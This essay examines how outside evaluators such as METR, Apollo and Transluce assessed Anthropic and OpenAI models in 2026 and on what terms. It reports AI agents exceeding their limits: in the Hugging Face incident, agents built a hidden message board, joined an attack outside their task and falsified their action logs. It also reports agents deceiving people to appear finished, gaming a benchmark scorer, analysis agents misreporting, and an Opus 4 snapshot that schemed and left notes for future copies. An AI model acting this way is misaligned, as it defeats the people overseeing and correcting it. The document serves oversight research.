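METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the reasoning than it had been in October, and it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there could be more.

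The two versions let readers separate what Anthropic wrote at first from what it wrote later. METR advises readers to use its review of the February version, since that was the report as it first received it. It expected the content of Anthropic's public report to become similar to the March version. The summary of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, still repeats the judgement that the evidence was generally clear but that more analysis would help in places. Publishing both reviews improves on the October review, in which readers have to find a footnote to learn how many problems there were originally.

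METR's third review was the most critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the report's section on this risk did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

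METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

METR again wrote a second review, covering the section as it expected Anthropic to revise it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) keeps the objections about calibration and about acceleration before full automation. It also notes that the section does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that UK AISI had already tested in April. When METR published its original review on 8 May, both the report and the review were therefore about a model that was no longer Anthropic's most capable. This is the first of the four abstraction errors, although METR disclosed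 the limit.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, even as it grew more critical of the reasoning. This may be because the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe in these ways, so the conclusion could be right even if the argument for it was weak. That is a simpler explanation than reluctance to contradict a company METR depends on for access, but it will become less plausible as models improve.

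In 2026, METR relied partly on evidence that exists only after a model is released, which is awkward for a norm of restraint. It would have been less confident about sabotage if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and its view of automated research rested partly on a similar absence of public reports. A reviewer deciding whether a new model should be released would not have this evidence and would probably object more often.

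Regular outside review is not guaranteed either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company, may request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. He also notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July. A month's delay would have seemed fine to him a year earlier, but no longer does.

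### One assessment of four developers

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates without human knowledge or permission. METR set this question itself, rather than starting from a developer's argument, and put it to all four companies at the same time.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each developer, and it also wrote the public report. The developers decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and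 made some minor edits in response to their comments.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information to judge what agents were able to do, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). To judge what agents might attempt, it looked at what they had actually done and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 such incidents. These came from published documents, METR's own tests and private reports by the companies. METR drew partly on its March test of Anthropic's monitoring systems to judge whether existing safeguards would stop the agents.

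METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. On hard tasks, agents often deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

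In a progress report to its donors, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. The claim is plausible, since no earlier assessment had covered internal agents at four competing companies. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the assessment probably falls between levels 1 and 2. Like a level 2 audit, it looked at companies rather than single products, but it covered only one month and relied heavily on what the companies chose to provide. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to hold anyone robustly accountable.

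Any of the four developers could have withdrawn at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company began the process and withdrew, so they can't criticize it for doing so.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because it wanted to keep good relations with them. There were also safety grounds for this, since a ranking by capability might have encouraged the companies to race. But customers and regulators can't penalise a company for weak safeguards if they don't know which company has them. A finding about all four puts some pressure on the industry but very little on any one developer. If METR keeps repeating the exercise, it could report whether each company has fixed the problems from the previous round.

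METR has since used inside data for longer, in an autumn assessment of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the assessment drew on about 11 weeks of data and on staff interviews. That makes it closer to level 2.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could hack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's designers had intended. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* said there were roughly 200 of these tasks. Agents assigned to them looked for other ways to get a passing score and discovered one another while doing so.

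On 8 July one agent set up a message board that OpenAI knew nothing about. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. They divided up the work, and some accepted the risk of failing their own tasks so they could gather information for the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July, though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

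OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They worked at its offices for six days in total. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The visit was planned to last only two days, at the end of July. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen only because the agents had used the message board. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view changed in big ways over the six days (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short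 leash*). They did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. The investigators had no right to the four extra days, without which they would have missed one of their main findings.

They did check whether the larger set was complete, by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find each one in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of it, because many transcripts had small gaps. An auditor at level 1 would normally have accepted OpenAI's word that the set was complete.

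The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to see what made it join the attack or how far it would have gone. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to ask for what they wanted.

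### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire level 1 audit would cost about the same amount. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An evaluator that had to pay for its own computing could not easily have done the same work.

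The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators considered one action plainly malicious and deceptive, but an agent's summary of it didn't make that clear. When the investigators had a second agent check, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

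GPT-5.6 Sol had been the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. Using another developer's model for the analysis would at least avoid having a model report on copies of itself. However, OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's model read its confidential records, unless the investigators ran an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers.

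These problems make the account of why the agents acted as they did less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators could check the counts against the records in several ways, but their account of the agents' reasons depends more on excerpts and summaries that the analysis agents selected.

### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI reported in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues investigated and concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers, but believed that the scorer would disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, because they already had them.

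The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. This is a new difficulty for any inquiry that relies on a developer's logs, because the logs may be wrong even if the developer hands over everything it has in good faith.

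OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed shortly before that a proper investigation of such an incident should cover both what happened and what caused it. The inquiry did much better at establishing what happened than what caused it.

| Question | Did the inquiry cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what instructions did they have? | Yes |
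| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning change? | Yes |
| Did the agents work together or hide their actions? | Yes |
| Did the benchmark itself contribute? | Yes, at OpenAI's request |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other conditions? | No |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | No |
| How well did OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation work? | No |

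The inquiry also covered a narrow period. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that they compromised its own infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that it had dealt with only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

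OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months in 38 pages, while the outside report is 91 pages long and covers roughly one week. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims. OpenAI also removed some information from the outside report about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that nuclear and aviation companies also have secrets to protect and still give outsiders access to their systems.

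The inquiry is hard to place on Brundage and colleagues' scale, which they designed for judging a company's present risks rather than a past event. The investigators had direct evidence and tested whether it was complete, as at level 2, but they had days instead of months. Their findings are strong evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but weak evidence about OpenAI's safety practices, which the agreement did not cover.

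After the incident, OpenAI said it would restrict agents' internet access, isolate them more strictly and put more resources into monitoring their reasoning, TechCentral.ie reports. It also planned to escalate alerts faster and to pause some activity when staff could not quickly explain an alert. Of these promises, the pause comes closest to a commitment to slow down. The investigators could not assess whether any of the changes would have stopped the attack, because the agreement excluded planned remedies.

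## Who controls access, publication and payment

Like the Hugging Face investigators, all evaluators who work inside a developer depend on an agreement with it. The agreement determines what they can see, whom they can question, what they can publish and who pays them. Developers can usually refuse terms they dislike, so the terms they accept are good evidence of how much independence they will tolerate.

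### The pledges and the negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. If he meant that literally, it is a demanding standard, because an employee who studies AI risk can normally read colleagues' messages, ask almost anyone on the research staff a question and follow up on a surprising answer without asking permission.

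Amodei also said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

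Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

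Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to pressure the companies. However, Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, such a clause gives it something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

In September, OpenAI had listed four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles it wanted them to follow. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that developers should get time to fix problems before findings are published. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. But if the finding is that a company has broken a promise, a delay makes less sense, because nobody can exploit the finding and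 the company gets longer to benefit from breaking the promise before its rivals can respond.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
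| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

UA.News reports that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with the six METR researchers in the third tier as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This may be as useful as the access to systems, because an evaluator can't request a document without knowing it exists.

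Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (the design of the networks) are off limits to the evaluators. The first two would rarely matter for judging catastrophic risk, but architecture could. For example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would weaken any monitor that reads the written reasoning. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

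Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to UA.News, these include the three kinds of information that METR normally cannot see, so Anthropic could redact any of it that METR staff came across by accident. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Otherwise, readers of a redacted report, such as the one METR published in November, could not tell whether a cut was trivial or damaging.

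According to Clubic, Anthropic wants its evaluators to meet four requirements:

- expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to be aligned;
- independence, with no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it;
- access that extends to training and safeguards;
- freedom to publish.

METR comes close to meeting all four. SecureBio doesn't yet meet the last, since it works in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's previous risk report, and is now reviewing the same chapter in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review. A trial period is reasonable for a new partner, but it means SecureBio has to criticise a company that will soon decide whether to grant it those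 rights.

Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has trouble meeting the second requirement because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic also has a much larger deal with Faculty's parent company, Accenture, under which each company committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty could therefore end up judging safeguards that Accenture helped to build. Anthropic may still get useful engineering advice from Faculty, but outsiders shouldn't treat Faculty's approval as independent confirmation that the safeguards work.

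### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements a month later, on 16 November. They are four separate pilots with different terms.

Apollo's four-month pilot is the longest of those with a stated length. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three questions.

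Apollo will get code, datasets and records of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and can query intermediate checkpoints. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it would make the company look bad. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo.

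METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's behaviour and of the monitoring. METR chooses its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

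The smallest of the dated pilots has the fullest public account of its terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). OpenAI will provide a handful of models, including at least one used only internally. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's written safety arguments, and can run some tests of its own. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and a temporary workspace.

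OpenAI screens the Transluce staff before they arrive, for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It keeps editorial control of its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

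Both exceptions are broad. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to remove almost any of it. The ban on results about internal-only models could do more harm. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in another one, it could not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the complete report, so the finding would at least reach people who outrank OpenAI's managers.

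Goodfire's agreement resembles consulting more than assessment, and Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's researchers will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more without the deal. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but a company that has been a takeover target, and may be one again, is poorly placed to criticise the likely buyer.

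### What employees can tell evaluators

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms the statement as its own) or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and publish what it finds. If those records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn only that the company had refused to confirm something about monitoring.

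There is a good argument for the attestation rule, because engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and an evaluator who printed every remark would publish mistakes. Attestation also puts the company's name behind a fact, which makes it harder to disown later. But Apollo could check unreliable remarks or report them as one employee's recollection. The rule also applies to reliable remarks, and OpenAI has the most reason to refuse attestation when they are embarrassing.

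OpenAI also controls who takes part in the conversations. It selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. A worried employee is unlikely to go ahead on those terms.

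### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She probably means Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their pilots mention researchers who can provide context. She said that employees tell evaluators what they are missing, and that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another.

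Mowshowitz adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. This is the most serious omission for a norm about the pace of development, because an evaluator could learn a great deal about the alignment of OpenAI's models without finding out whether the company had delayed anything when it said it would. Transluce and OpenAI do plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions.

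Mother Jones objects that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI ultimately decides much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. Its publisher has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, makes the same basic point about its own pilot, writing that its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

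OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can request company statements about what they have learned informally through an existing process. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

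The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ so much, but not why all of them fall short of what Altman promised, since Anthropic had agreed to nearly employee-like terms with METR a month earlier. OpenAI now presents the pilots as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, which asks only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and it has probably done enough to meet that standard. It has not yet kept Altman's pledge, but still could if the follow-up assessments are as broad as OpenAI suggests.

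### The agreements side by side

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. The table below compares their recommendations with the three agreements whose terms are clearest. It combines their questions on duration and timing into one. The last two rows use conditions from AEF-1, the standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations.

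| | Recommended | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert alignment or control | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| How they get information | Same access as staff doing similar work | Roughly that, with three exclusions | Agreed models and records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
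| How long and when | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up intended |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | No pay; team kept separate within METR | OpenAI may withhold information on listed grounds | No pay; OpenAI approves staff |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly; narrow redactions | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; redactions of confidential information; attestation | One report; redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
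| Where disputes can go | A senior employee, the board, then government if needed | The public, over redactions | The public, over redactions and refused attestations | Executives, then a board committee |
| At least 20 business days | Often needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator discloses its working conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three agreements do well on disclosure. METR told Reuters that its report would describe its scope, access and other limitations. Apollo considers its right to explain such limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will document its conditions following AEF-1.

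Time is also less of a problem than in pre-release testing. Transluce will have nearly 30 working days, excluding holidays, whereas SecureBio had four to test GPT-6 Astra. But Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment because the systems and safeguards change quickly. They would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap, as long as serious incidents also trigger new investigations. If the next incident happens after a four-month visit ends, outsiders will have to negotiate for access again, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

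The largest differences in the table are in how evaluators get information. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give the evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR is close to this, because it starts from an employee's access and lists exceptions. OpenAI starts from a list of what the assessor needs and adds to it on request. OpenAI's approach works if everybody knows in advance where the problem is. An assessor at OpenAI who had started with the agents that attacked Hugging Face might never have asked for records of a message board that OpenAI did not know about.

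None of the three sets of published terms provides for taking an unresolved safety concern to a government. Charnock and colleagues recommend this only for especially serious concerns that other mechanisms have failed to resolve. Transluce comes closest to having an outside route, since it can go to the Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve a dispute. The committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it is only partly independent of the company.

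### The dismissals of October 2026

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, has said that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

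All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against OpenAI, their former employer, and their criticism doesn't settle whether they broke a confidentiality rule. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to dismiss them, since a researcher who believes in outside oversight can still hand over something the company had agreed to protect.

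The effect on those who stayed may be similar in either case. OpenAI employees now know that they can be dismissed for sharing too much with outsiders, but they may not know how much is too much, so they will probably be cautious. METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, but privacy helps only if employees are confident that they are allowed to speak frankly. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Charnock and colleagues include legal protections among the terms that developers and evaluators should agree on beforehand.

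### Selection and dependence

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. The Gujarat trial showed how much this can distort reports when the inspected company also pays the inspector. METR and Transluce don't take payment, and even Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke Altman's pledge, calls OpenAI's assessors good choices. So there is little sign so far that developers have chosen evaluators for being lenient.

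The larger risk comes after an evaluator has been chosen. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and companies, and several of the 2026 agreements make it more so by leaving the next stage undecided. SecureBio may move to a higher tier, Transluce hopes for a longer assessment in 2027, and METR is waiting to agree on a second one at OpenAI. Each has something to lose from a harsh report. Even an honest evaluator can soften a sentence or drop a line of inquiry, believing that it is protecting future access for the public's benefit.

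Apollo's experience shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position can be. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers needed the same access as employees. Seven weeks later it accepted a pilot at OpenAI limited to approved contacts and an agreed list of models, and called it a first step. OpenAI lost little by offering less than Apollo had asked for, and Apollo may well have been right to accept, since four months inside OpenAI will probably teach it more than a refusal would have.

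Free access to models makes evaluators dependent on developers even if the developers don't pay them. METR lists its past risk assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. It also lists three reports, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, that it completed with no company involvement. Anyone can download those models. METR could buy ordinary access to a closed model after release, but it can't buy an unreleased checkpoint, a version without safeguards or a desk in the developer's office.

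More funding would therefore solve only part of the problem. Donors could pay for computing, which would stop a developer from cutting off an investigation by withdrawing credits, but they can't buy evaluators access to the models. A common body that assigned evaluators could help more, if developers agreed to admit whoever it sent. OpenAI and Anthropic could also give an evaluator a fixed term of a year or two, during which they could not remove it for an unwelcome report. Neither change requires a new law, though developers would give up control they now have.

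People also move between evaluators and AI developers, so an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to soften criticism of it now. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period could protect independence by stopping an assessor from taking a job at OpenAI straight after the assessment. If it only stopped the assessor from joining a rival, it could protect trade secrets but not independence.

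Some measures against leaks could make evaluators more dependent on developers. Reuters reports that the companies discussed preventing anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to individuals, METR could staff two separate teams. If it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator could embed staff at only one developer at a time, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is a better approach. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The drawback is that METR's other staff can't check that work.

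### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have secrets worth protecting. Details of a training method can save a rival months of work, and some could help someone build a dangerous model without safeguards. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, which makes a leak more damaging. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded evaluators are more likely than remote testers to come across secrets unrelated to their assignment.

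Secrecy can also help a voluntary norm slow development. If a report revealed how one company made a large improvement, others could copy it and go faster. Developers would also have less reason to admit evaluators who passed useful research to competitors. And employees may write more openly about a problem when they don't expect a newspaper to print their notes.

A company's most valuable secrets are often relevant to safety, because how it trained a model affects both how capable the model is and what it learned to do when unobserved. For example, OpenAI cut material about its research model's training from the Hugging Face report, although this was where readers most needed more evidence.

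Charnock and colleagues list ways to protect secrets without removing material from the report. Developers can vet the evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they take off site. Most of these measures have little effect on what the public learns. Supervision is the exception, because employees are less likely to speak freely when a member of the lab's staff is watching. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having lab staff watch the embedded teams at work.

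Developers may also want secrecy because a finding could embarrass them or be used against them in court. Charnock and colleagues accept this concern as real and suggest agreeing on procedures for publication and for legal demands for documents. But it is a weaker reason for redaction than protecting a training method, because outside evaluation is meant to reveal such findings. Apollo's agreement rightly allows redactions of confidential information but not of findings that are merely unfavourable. Sometimes the same sentence will be both confidential and unfavourable, and under these agreements OpenAI makes the first decision about what to redact.

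Anthropic defends its approach by comparing METR's team to bank examiners, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Examiners can be useful while keeping secrets from the public because they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR has no such authority behind it, so its power comes mostly from what Anthropic allows it to publish.

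## Release decisions: what developers did with the findings

A finding can restrain a developer without becoming public if it reaches the people who decide whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough about several decisions in 2025 and 2026 to show, at least partly, who found a problem, who decided how to respond and what changed.

### Who makes the decision

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, describes how the company decided what level of safeguards the model needed. An internal group, the Frontier Red Team, tested several snapshots of the model and wrote a report on its dangerous capabilities. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, wrote a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, received both documents and made the decision.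 Anthropic counted outside tests as one of several kinds of evidence it gathered during the process.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and judges whether a model has reached a threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it makes these judgements through "a holistic process" in which it also weighs threat models and safeguards. Outsiders may learn how this works in practice from Transluce's second assessment, planned for 2027.

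Neither procedure gives an outside evaluator a veto, and the frameworks don't guarantee outside tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" and that Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". The developer judges what is appropriate or feasible, so it can release a model that no outsider has tested and still comply with its framework. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model.

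If a framework ties certain safeguards to a fixed capability threshold, an outside evaluator who shows that a model has crossed the threshold has a strong argument for the safeguards. Since February 2026, however, Anthropic's framework has put less emphasis on thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that it relied increasingly on subjective judgements of capability, because the model already did so well on many objective tests. Relying on tests that no longer measure anything would be worse, but an evaluator will find it harder to show that a subjective judgement is wrong.

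### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. The snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it reach a goal. It tried to write worms (programs that spread themselves from computer to computer), forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it didn't consider the snapshot capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

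Anthropic had made similar observations itself. It traced most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. While investigating, staff found that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained such prompts. The omission was only part of the cause, and Anthropic made several other changes to the training. It reports that the released model very rarely obeys such instructions.

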